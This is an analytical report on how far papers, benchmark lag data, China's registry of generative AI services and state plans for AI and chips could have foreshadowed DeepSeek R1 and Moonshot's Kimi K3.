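Storing all the earlier outputs takes a lot of memory, so Moonshot also designed a version that uses less. It adds up the layers' outputs within each block and applies the weights to the block totals. K3 uses this version. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) reports that K3's 93 layers form eight blocks, so each layer draws on at most nine sources, including the original input.

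In Moonshot's experiments, a model with the block version matched a standard model while using 20 per cent less training compute, DeepLearning.AI reported in *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Chen and colleagues added the method to the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear design, trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, and found better results on every task they tested. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka puts the added cost at about 4 per cent for training and 2 per cent for running the model.

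### Both methods in K3

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the post that announced the model, named Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals as the model's foundations. The details became public on 27 July, when Moonshot released the weights with a configuration file that lists the type of every layer. In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) read the layer pattern from this file: K3 has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of full attention. The 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear has the same three-to-one pattern, though K3 is 58 times as large. According to SemiAnalysis, every fourth layer up to layer 92 uses full attention, as does layer 93.

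The memory saving also carried over. By codepointer's figures, the attention memory for a million-token text is about 28 gigabytes, compared with 107 if all 93 layers used full attention. That is a saving of 74 per cent, almost exactly what the 2025 paper had reported.

Raschka calls K3 "essentially a scaled-up production version" of Kimi Linear. The only new component he names shrinks the data that goes into the experts, and he notes that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra already had essentially the same one. K3 also uses a version of the training procedure Muon. Moonshot had tested Muon in its February 2025 paper on the Moonlight model and reported that it roughly doubled training efficiency.

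The table gives the time from each publication to the release of R1 on 20 January 2025 or K3 on 16 July 2026.

| Method | Publication | Reported result | Later use | Lead time in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and shared experts | *DeepSeekMoE*, 11 January 2024 | Level with LLaMA 2 7B for about 40% of the computing | R1; K3 | 12; 30 |
| Group relative policy optimisation | *DeepSeekMath*, 5 February 2024 | From 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH | R1 | 11.5 |
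| Compressed attention memory | V2 paper, 7 May 2024 | 93.3% less attention memory | R1; K3 | 8.5; 26 |
| Reasoning preview | R1-Lite, 20 November 2024 (no paper) | Level with o1-preview on several benchmarks | R1 | 2 |
| V3 base model | V3 report, 27 December 2024 | Comparable to leading closed models | R1 | Under 1 |
| Muon | Moonlight paper, February 2025 | About twice the training efficiency | K3 | 17 |
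| Kimi Delta Attention | *Kimi Linear*, 30 October 2025 | 14% less training compute; up to 75% less attention memory | K3 | 8.5 |
| Attention Residuals | *Attention Residuals*, 16 March 2026 | 20% less training compute | K3 | 4 |

All the figures in the results column come from the developers' own tests. The lead times are long enough to be useful to an analyst, but they could be calculated only in hindsight, by counting back from models already known. A reader of the Kimi Linear paper in November 2025 could not have known that the release was 8.5 months away.

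### What the papers did not reveal

The biggest gap was the size of the next model. Kimi Linear had 48 billion parameters and Moonshot's largest model at the time had a trillion, so a successor of almost any size was plausible. Even on launch day, outsiders could not tell how much computing K3 needed for each token. Moonshot disclosed that K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters and used 16 of its 896 experts at a time, but not how many parameters were active. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated 50 billion. That is exactly 16/896 of the total, so the estimate probably left out the parts of the model that work on every token. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), later gave the figure as 104 billion. An estimate of K3's training compute based on the earlier figure would have been too low by a factor of about two.

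The papers were also vague about training data, except for *DeepSeekMath*, which explained how DeepSeek had selected 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from the web. The V3 report described that model's 14.8 trillion training tokens only in general terms. Moonshot trained Kimi Linear on text collected for K2, but outsiders could not inspect that collection or see what Moonshot was adding to it for K3.

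A reader also could not tell whether a method would still work in a much larger model. K3 has about 60 times as many active parameters as the largest model in Moonshot's compute-saving tests. In remarks translated by Schneider and colleagues, participants at a closed meeting of Chinese researchers and investors six days after R1's release warned that methods that save compute on 2,000 chips may fail on 10,000, where keeping the training run stable matters more. K3 needed several new fixes to keep training stable. codepointer describes one that spreads work evenly across the model's 896 experts, which was needed because DeepSeek's earlier technique adjusted too slowly or overshot with that many experts.

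Readers could not have predicted K3's efficiency from the published gains either. Multiplying the gains reported for Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals gives a combined gain of about 1.45-fold, well short of the 2.5-fold improvement over K2 that Moonshot claimed. This estimate is rough because the two gains may overlap, but much of the improvement must have come from elsewhere, such as sparser use of experts and better data.

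Moonshot's releases also made the papers harder to interpret. K2.7-Code, the closest model before K3, still used the older attention and eight of 384 experts, according to hfviewer (2026), a site that maps the structure of released models. An analyst in June 2026 could reasonably have thought that Moonshot had tested Kimi Delta Attention and decided against it for its main models.

### Published methods that led nowhere

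Researchers publish many changes to the standard design, each with evidence that it helps, and most never appear in a leading model. The table includes only methods that did, so it can't show how useful such a paper is as a warning.

A Tencent team provided a better sample two months before K3. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters with each of 19 published changes, keeping the data and settings the same. Only two changes gave a clear improvement on 12 benchmarks, and one of those then failed to train at three billion parameters. A similar study in 2021 found that about five of more than 40 changes helped.

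The team's sample included Attention Residuals, which lowered average accuracy from 48.3 to 42.2 per cent in the smaller model and from 49.9 to 43.2 per cent in the larger one. An analyst who waited for independent confirmation would have ruled out the method in May 2026, but it appeared in K3 in July.

Later tests suggest that the Tencent result was unusual. Su, an independent researcher, tried 32 versions of the method in a model of half a billion parameters, four of them with Moonshot's original matching, and all 32 beat the standard design. Another developer's report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), found improvements of three to five points on several benchmarks in models of five to 15 billion parameters. Su's model was smaller than either of Tencent's, so size alone does not explain the difference. Tencent's version of the method or its fixed training settings may be the cause,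 and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their shared settings put some methods at a disadvantage. They also state that DeepSeek-V3 used another of their 19 changes, hyper-connections, which DeepSeek's report on V3 does not mention.

Hyper-connections give each layer several parallel running totals. They also did badly in the Tencent test, lowering accuracy at 1.2 billion parameters and failing to train at three billion. Raschka points out that DeepSeek V4 nevertheless contains a modified version. Softpick, the only change that passed both of Tencent's tests, does not appear in Moonshot's description of K3. Independent small-scale testing would therefore have led an analyst to expect the wrong changes in the two companies' upcoming models.

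DeepSeek's own papers also contained false leads. *DeepSeekMath* had found that scoring each step of a solution worked better than scoring only the final answer. In August 2024, DeepSeek's paper on a theorem-proving model relied on tree search, which explores many possible next steps and returns to the promising ones. Each method looked like a natural route to a reasoning model, but in January 2025 DeepSeek listed both among its unsuccessful attempts to build R1. Similarly, in February 2025 Moonshot published a different way of handling long texts, called mixture of block attention, which it was already using in its Kimi service. Moonshot does not list it among K3's components.

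A somewhat better sign is that a company keeps using its own method in larger models. Before R1, DeepSeek scaled its version of mixture of experts from 16 billion parameters to 236 billion and then 671 billion. It also used compressed attention memory and group relative policy optimisation in both V2 and V3. By the end of 2024 there was little doubt that these methods worked at scale. The only public evidence for Kimi Delta Attention before K3 was one 48-billion-parameter model and the experiments around it. Predicting K3's design was therefore much riskier than predicting R1's, even though Moonshot had published its method just as openly.

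## Released models and the Chinese model register as a running record

Outsiders can test a released model, so each release gives dated evidence of what its developer can do, whereas a paper describes what the developer has tried. A series of releases also provides a simple way to estimate when Chinese developers will match the newest American model, by adding the time they usually take to that model's release date. This method gives a date almost three months too late for R1 but is more accurate for K3.

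### Chinese models from 2020 to 2022

*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 large models that Chinese laboratories released between 2020 and 2022, none of them from DeepSeek or Moonshot. Ding and Xiao chose the most significant models by parameter count and training compute, including some that handle images as well as text. They recorded who built and funded each model, which chips it used and how it scored, and they interviewed researchers at leading laboratories.

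They concluded that the best Chinese models were not far behind Western ones. Some of their evidence came from benchmarks, such as the record that the English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. They also compared parameter counts. OpenAI announced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020, and Huawei and its partners released PanGu-α, with 207 billion, 11 months later.

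Model size was a poor guide to training compute. Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α early, after using only about a fifth of GPT-3's compute. In Ding and Xiao's sample, the first model to exceed GPT-3's compute was Yuan 1.0, which the server maker Inspur released in October 2021, over 16 months after GPT-3.

In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview, Ding said he thought Western observers consistently overestimated Chinese AI. He estimated that Chinese laboratories had produced models as capable as GPT-3 about one and a half to two years after OpenAI. By the time of the interview, OpenAI had moved on to ChatGPT, which depended on training with human feedback, and Ding had not seen a paper in which a Chinese laboratory used this technique on a large language model.

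Ding's main example of overestimation was Wu Dao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed non-profit laboratory, announced in the summer of 2021. It supposedly had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and English-language coverage called it the largest language model ever trained. Ding and Xiao found that the name covered several separate models, including one for text and one for generating images. The academy claimed record results on nine benchmarks, but no paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, and there was no public interface for outsiders to try it. According to Ding, nobody talked about it two years later.

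A huge parameter count is weak evidence of progress by itself, especially for a mixture-of-experts model. Alibaba's M6-10T, also from 2021, had ten trillion parameters, about 40 times as many as Yuan 1.0, but took roughly one seventy-fifth of the compute to train, by Ding and Xiao's figures. It is more useful to check whether outsiders can run an announced model. In January 2023, Ding and Xiao found only four Chinese models or platforms that were open to the public. K3 also made headlines for its size, but developers could test it from the first day.

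### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Models from different years are hard to compare because the tests that distinguished the models of 2021 are too easy for those of 2026, and the newer tests are too hard for the older models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the Epoch AI paper behind the ECI, solves this by linking benchmarks through models that have scores on more than one of them.

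The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so for a model with a capability of 150 the exponent is −0.21 × 4.6, or about −0.97, and the expected score is 72 per cent. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the same model's expected score is 59 per cent. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with capabilities close to 145.4, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

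A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It uses only benchmark scores, not a model's release date, developer or compute. Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models are meaningful.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are, and may publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces the problem of selective reporting by running some of the tests itself. The *FAQ* also acknowledges that scores change whenever Epoch AI adds data and repeats the fit, even for models whose own results have not changed.

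Small changes in model scores can change the measured lag. In data through December 2025, Epoch AI scored Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking 1.7 points below OpenAI's o3 and reported that no Chinese model had yet surpassed o3, which was then eight months old. In the September 2026 scores, the difference is just under one point. Epoch AI treats models within one point of each other as equal, so Kimi K2 Thinking now counts as having matched o3 in November 2025.

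### The lag between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and counts back to the last time the leading American model was no better. The 14-month lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

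This average lag is slightly too long for forecasting a release, because it includes the days just before each new Chinese model, when the lag is longest.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 points a year after OpenAI introduced them in September 2024. A Chinese model three points below the frontier would be about six months behind at the old pace but under three months at the new one.

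For each American model that set a new record, the table gives the first Chinese model to reach the same level, using Epoch AI's September 2026 scores and its one-point rule.

| American model | Release | First Chinese model at that level | Release | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Qwen2-72B | 7 June 2024 | 14.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 6.7 |
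| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 3.0 |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | DeepSeek R1 (May version) | 28 May 2025 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 3.8 |
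| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 6.7 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March 2026 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March 2026 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 5.3 |

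China's lag behind the United States fell sharply in 2024 and has since stayed between about four and eight months. A more recent figure from Epoch AI, an average lag of four months since January 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with the United States, so it doesn't show a further fall.

### A hindcast of R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Adding the average lag of seven months gives an expected date of 12 April 2025 for a Chinese equivalent. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview. Adding the full range of four to 14 months gives a period from 12 January to 12 November 2025, and R1 came out in the second week of that period.

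This hindcast is unfair because the average and the range include R1 and the models that followed it. An analyst in 2024 had only the first five rows of the table. Those rows average 6.8 months, which gives 7 April 2025, almost the same date as before.

This agreement rests on little evidence. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, GPT-4 was the only model in the table that a Chinese developer had matched, and its lag of almost 15 months would have put a Chinese equivalent of o1-preview in December 2025. The other four matches all came a week later, from a single release by Alibaba. If the analyst had then excluded GPT-4 as out of date, the average lag of the other four would have given early February 2025, about two weeks after R1 appeared. That would have been a good forecast, but the analyst had no strong reason at the time to prefer it to April.

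Even this version uses hindsight, since it relies on scores from 2026. Nobody could have calculated the ECI in its present form in 2024, because GPT-5, one of its two fixed points, did not yet exist. Ding's estimate for GPT-3 was available then, and applying it to o1-preview gives a date between March and September 2026, at least 13 months after R1.

R1 came out earlier than every version of the rule predicted, though in most cases by three months or less. An analyst who followed the releases closely would have expected a Chinese reasoning model in the first half of 2025. The R1-Lite preview of November 2024 was a reason to expect one sooner.

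### The same rule applied to K3

The last six rows of the table allow a fairer test of Epoch AI's seven-month average, because those matches came after December 2025, when the data behind the average end. In all six cases, the Chinese model appeared within eight weeks of the date given by the seven-month rule. For GPT-5.2 Pro that date is 11 July 2026, and K3 came out on 16 July.

The five-day difference is partly luck. Epoch AI scores K3 at 157.3, with a margin of error of about two and a half points in each direction, or roughly two months of frontier progress. K3 also matched GPT-5.3 Codex, for which the rule gives 5 September. Still, anyone using the average lag would have expected a Chinese model of about K3's level in the summer of 2026. People who found K3 shocking were probably relying on something else, such as the absence of a Chinese model that good in June.

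The rule does not predict which firm will make the next match. Alibaba made the most recent match before R1 and the most recent before K3, so an analyst who expected Alibaba to succeed again would have been wrong both times.

It also assumes that the causes of the lag stay the same. In *["How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing](S14)*

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the capability of Chinese models comes partly from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the past lag would be a poor guide to how quickly they could catch up.

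### Open models before R1

Chinese open models can also be compared with American open models rather than with the frontier. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models and found that the best Chinese ones overtook the best American ones in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. Its main evidence came from Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two unnamed models. A separate index of benchmark results also showed the change in late 2024.

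This happened less than four weeks before R1. Lambert and Brand published their analysis over a year later, but the Arena rankings were public at the time. Epoch AI's scores are consistent with those rankings. V3 has 133.1 points, ahead of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the best-known American open model of 2024, which has 129.0. V3 was still almost ten points below OpenAI's o1 and had not reached the frontier.

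Readers could also use V3 to estimate R1's level. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 6.7 points more than the GPT-4o version that preceded it. If reasoning training had improved V3 by the same amount, the result would have been 139.8, and R1 scored 139.7. The estimate is less reliable than this match suggests, because using the full o1 instead of o1-preview gives 146.7. Still, it suggests that a reader who knew about V3 and OpenAI's progress had good reason to expect a model at least as good as o1-preview.

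Downloads were a much later signal. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese open models passed American ones in total downloads only in late July 2025, six months after R1. Before K3, the totals also drew attention to the wrong company, Alibaba rather than Moonshot. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models. Models with under ten billion parameters make up about three quarters of all downloads, which favours a company like Alibaba that releases many small models over one like Moonshot that releases a few very large ones.

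### The Chinese register of AI services

Companies must register generative AI tools with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, before offering them to the public. The regulator publishes a list giving each tool's name, developer, province and a short description.

Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* collected these records up to April 2025 and counted 3,739 tools. Many were simple products, such as customer-service chatbots. To find the more serious developers, Trivium kept only the tools that other businesses could build on, which left 1,104 from roughly 650 companies. The report concluded that so much competition made DeepSeek "more of an inevitability than an anomaly".

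That may be true of China as a whole, but the register contained no sign that DeepSeek would be the company to succeed. Alibaba had 66 registrations and Tencent 52. DeepSeek and Moonshot had three each, the fewest of the 20 companies Trivium listed. Trivium warns that the number of registrations mostly reflects how many apps and subsidiaries a company has.

Qian's article *China's AI Landscape*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the analysis to more than 6,000 records up to November 2025. Private companies had registered most of the models, while state-owned companies and public institutions mainly built tools for particular uses. This was useful to anyone deciding whom to watch, because government-sponsored laboratories had played a large part in the models Ding and Xiao studied.

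The register is far less useful for dating progress. Qian says it generally lists a model family once and does not show new versions. V3 and R1 share one entry, and so do the successive Kimi models. Approval typically takes two to five months, so even a new entry appears well after the developer finished the model. The register also leaves out military systems, tools that companies use only internally, and services offered abroad.

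Local subsidies distort the numbers further. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its maximum reward for registering a model from two million to five million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and dozens of cities make similar payments. A rise in registrations may therefore reflect larger subsidies rather than more capable companies.

### Whether the record will continue

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that open-source releases or papers have already made public, and promises simpler licensing for other open-source exports.

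R1 and K3 should therefore remain available. It is less clear whether future models will be, because their weights are not public until the developer releases them. If the final rules require even a simple licence to release weights, the government could delay or refuse the release of a particular model. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

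A general end to open releases seems unlikely in the near future. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) traces official support for open technology from the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015 to a 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called for open-source development. It also finds that Chinese developers made working copies of open language-model projects more often around the times when the United States tightened its restrictions. The government has a reason to protect openness because it helps China depend less on foreign technology.

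It is more plausible that companies will withhold only some of their models, as some already do. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max as available only through a paid interface, although Alibaba has released many smaller Qwen models openly. Outsiders can still benchmark such models, so the lag series could continue, but they cannot inspect the models' design as they did with K3 when Moonshot released its configuration file. If a developer kept its best model entirely private, the series would omit it and overstate the lag.

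## State plans for AI and chips, and what came of them

The Chinese government publishes its technology goals years in advance, often with numerical targets and deadlines. After R1's release, Ferguson cited Beijing's policy of self-sufficiency as one reason nobody should have been surprised. Several of the deadlines have now passed, so the plans can be compared with the results.

### The 2017 plan for AI

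The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. A full English translation, DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), followed on 1 August, so foreign analysts did not need Chinese to read it. Under the plan, Chinese AI was to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020, some of its technologies were to lead the world by 2025, and China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

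The only numerical targets in these goals are for the size of the industry. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and one trillion by 2030, or growth of about 22 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20 per cent a year from 2025 to 2030. Whether China meets these targets depends on which companies officials count as core. The targets also have little to do with the quality of models, since a country could meet them by selling facial-recognition cameras.

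The goal for 2020 is so vague that people who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether it was met. Singer and Sheehan (2025) write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition in the early 2020s. But Ding estimates that Chinese laboratories did not match OpenAI's GPT-3 until late 2021 or 2022.

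The research areas named in the goals include swarm intelligence, brain-inspired intelligence and autonomous systems, but not large language models, so readers could hardly have foreseen those models from the plan. The omission is understandable because Google researchers had published the transformer less than a month before officials completed the plan. According to Singer and Sheehan, Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as a set of applications such as surveillance, speech recognition and industrial automation.

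The plan's account of China's weaknesses has held up better than its goals. Officials admitted that China lacked major original results in areas including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and chips are still the clearest gap nine years later.

### Made in China 2025 and its chip targets

In May 2015 the State Council issued Made in China 2025, a programme to upgrade ten industries (CSET, *Made in China 2025*). That autumn an official advisory committee published a roadmap with detailed chip figures, available in English as CSET's *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2020). The committee expected Chinese-made chips to meet 41 per cent of domestic demand in 2015, 49 per cent in 2020 and 75 per cent in 2030.

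*Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, gives the actual figure for 2020 as 16.6 per cent. This was two thirds below the target, but much of the gap was probably there from the start. The research firm IC Insights calculated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, made 15.7 per cent of the chips the country used in 2019, and that companies with headquarters in China made only 6.1 per cent, as Ye reported in *China to fall short of Made in China 2025 localisation target*. If the roadmap's 41 per cent for 2015 had been calculated on the same basis as the 15.7 per cent, China's share would have dropped by more than half in four years, while the government was investing heavily in the industry. Either the committee counted something broader or its starting figure was wrong. Dan Kim and John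 VerWey, two semiconductor analysts whom Blaugher and colleagues quote, thought that the roadmap overstated how competitive the industry already was.

Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua professor and deputy chairman of China's chip industry association, gave different figures, putting the domestic share at 13 per cent in 2013 and 41.4 per cent in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Goals of 'Made in China 2025' Are Unachievable*. By his figures, China reached the level the roadmap gave for 2015 in 2022.

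Sources disagree even on what the target was. Tiffert, in a timeline of Chinese chip policy published by the Hoover Institution, puts it at 40 per cent of chip consumption by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. The South China Morning Post reported that Li Yizhong, a former industry minister, gave figures of 40 and 75 per cent for key components in the same two years. Blaugher and colleagues link the 70 per cent figure to basic components and materials across the whole economy, and note that the roadmap's chip figures were a projection rather than an explicit target.

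China fell short of the target in all of these versions. Blaugher and colleagues expected local manufacturers to supply about 30 per cent of the country's chips by the end of 2025. IC Insights had forecast in 2020 that China would reach only about 23 per cent, a third of the official 70 per cent target. That forecast was too low, but it was much closer than the target and could be made from the production rate at the time alone.

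China's chip industry grew despite missing the targets. Its share of world capacity for the older logic chips used in cars and household appliances rose from 19 per cent in 2015 to 33 per cent in 2023. Blaugher and colleagues therefore call the targets a poor indicator of what Chinese chipmakers had gained.

Blaugher and colleagues judge that China broadly met its goals in about half of the ten industries. Mischer's *Made in China 2025*, a comment for the German research institute MERICS, is stricter. It counts high-tech ships and biopharmaceuticals as moderate successes, while Blaugher and colleagues say China met most of its goals in both. The only industries that both assessments count as clear successes are electric vehicles and electrical equipment such as solar panels. Both list advanced chips among the shortfalls.

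### The state chip funds

In 2014 the government set up a national chip investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, with about $20 billion. Tiffert records a second round of about $32 billion in 2019, and a third raised $47.5 billion in May 2024. Blaugher and colleagues estimate that state-led investment, including provincial and other central support, was over $150 billion by 2024, about three times what the US CHIPS Act set aside for chip production.

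The money helped most with older technology. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, became the world's third largest in early 2024, with 6 per cent of global revenue. But in 2023 Chinese companies met only 9.6 per cent of domestic demand for the equipment that makes more advanced chips. Blaugher and colleagues explain that China tended to miss its goals where a few strong foreign companies controlled the know-how and a newcomer had to invest heavily before earning anything.

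This may be one reason Chinese companies came closer to the frontier in language models than in chips. Training a leading model is also expensive, but researchers had published many of the methods.

### AI Plus and the 2026 five-year plan

At the end of 2024, Chinese leaders announced the AI Plus initiative, a campaign to spread AI through the whole economy. The State Council's detailed policy followed on 26 August 2025, seven months after R1. Its main target, as translated in CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), is a "penetration rate" for smart devices and AI agents of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. The target does not specify whether this is a share of people, companies or devices, so officials will have considerable freedom to decide whether they have met it.

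A related policy for factories has targets that are easier to count. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* lists 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and the use of three to five general-purpose models throughout manufacturing, all by 2027. These are goals for the use of AI, so meeting or missing them would not by itself show how close China's models are to the frontier.

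The national legislature adopted the current five-year plan at a session that ended on 12 March 2026, according to the defence publisher Janes. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) noted that it was the first such plan since the United States restricted chip sales. None of the 20 main indicators listed in EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, concerns chips or AI models. The closest is the share of core digital industries in the economy, which is due to rise from 10.5 per cent in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030. The government classes this target as "anticipatory", whereas its targets for forest cover and grain production are binding.

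The text of the plan is more ambitious than the table. It promises "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other technologies, and calls for high-performance AI chips, more efficient training methods and studies of very large computing clusters. But it contains much less that can be checked than the 2015 roadmap did. Officials may have become wary of setting numerical targets after missing so many. Foreign reaction is another possible reason. Mischer writes that Beijing dropped the Made in China 2025 slogan after complaints from Washington and Brussels but continued the project.

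Official claims of success need the same caution as official targets. In March 2026 the state planning agency reported that China "now leads the world" in research and application in fields including AI, according to GDN Online. The best Chinese models were still more than half a year behind the best American ones on the ECI at the time.

### Scoring the plans

| Plan | Target | Deadline | Measure | Outcome |
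|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 chip roadmap | Meet 49% of domestic demand | 2020 | Share of demand | Missed: 16.6% |
| 2015 chip roadmap | Mass-produce 16/14-nanometre chips | 2020 | Production | Met by SMIC, on a small scale |
| 2015 chip roadmap | Half of chipmaking equipment from Chinese suppliers | 2020 | Share of domestic market | Missed: 16% in late 2024 |
| Made in China 2025 | 70% self-sufficiency, as usually quoted for chips | 2025 | Share of demand | Missed: about 30% expected |
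| 2015 chip roadmap | Meet 75% of domestic demand | 2030 | Share of demand | Not yet due |
| 2017 AI plan | In step with advanced levels | 2020 | None | Too vague to score |
| 2017 AI plan | Core industry above 150 billion, then 400 billion yuan | 2020, 2025 | Industry size | Depends on which companies count |
| 2017 AI plan | Some technologies lead the world | 2025 | None | Too vague to score |
| 2017 AI plan | World's primary AI innovation centre | 2030 | None | Not yet due; too vague to score |
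| AI Plus | Over 70%, then 90% penetration of smart devices and agents | 2027, 2030 | Share of an unspecified total | Not yet due; too vague to score |
| AI + Manufacturing | 1,000 industrial agents | 2027 | Count | Not yet due |
| 2026 five-year plan | Decisive breakthroughs in chips | 2030 | None | Not yet due; too vague to score |
| 2026 five-year plan | Core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP | 2030 | Share of GDP | Not yet due |

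Only four targets in the table are clear enough to score and have reached their deadlines. All four concern chips, and China met one of them. Most of the AI goals are too vague to judge as met or missed.

The plans got the direction of progress right. But the government had announced large improvements in all ten Made in China 2025 industries, and in some of them the improvements did not arrive on time, so an announcement alone was weak evidence of future progress. The plans also gave almost no indication of how capable Chinese language models would become.

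The plans also did not help predict when R1 would appear. The 2017 plan set deadlines of 2020, 2025 and 2030 because Chinese planning runs in five-year periods. R1's release in January 2025 matched the plan's promise of major breakthroughs by that year, but nobody had worked out how long a reasoning model would take. The plan could not have named DeepSeek either, because Liang founded the firm six years later.

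The plans were best at predicting the government's own behaviour. The 2015 roadmap recommended enlarging the chip fund or adding second and third phases, and both phases followed, in 2019 and 2024. The plans are therefore worth reading closely to forecast Chinese state spending, but they are much less useful for forecasting what that spending will achieve.

### Did the state produce DeepSeek?

The state arguably made DeepSeek's success likely without planning it. Zegart and Johnston found that most of the company's researchers trained at Chinese universities. The government had invested in those universities for decades, and government-backed laboratories had helped build many earlier Chinese models. Singer and Sheehan describe a system of state venture funds that dates from 2005 and grew by an average of 238 funds a year between 2013 and 2018. They add that censorship and regulation kept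 most large Western competitors out of the Chinese market, which helped domestic companies grow quickly.

With its 2017 AI plan, the government was at least partly joining an investment boom that companies had started. China's share of world equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, but the plan came out in the second half of that year. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) reported that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

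DeepSeek's history suggests that state support played little part in its progress. A hedge fund paid for its work, and it obtained its Nvidia chips before US rules covered them, according to *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a 2025 commentary by Huw Roberts for RUSI, a British defence think tank. The state's largest technology investment, in domestic chips, therefore contributed little or nothing to the training of V3, R1's base model.

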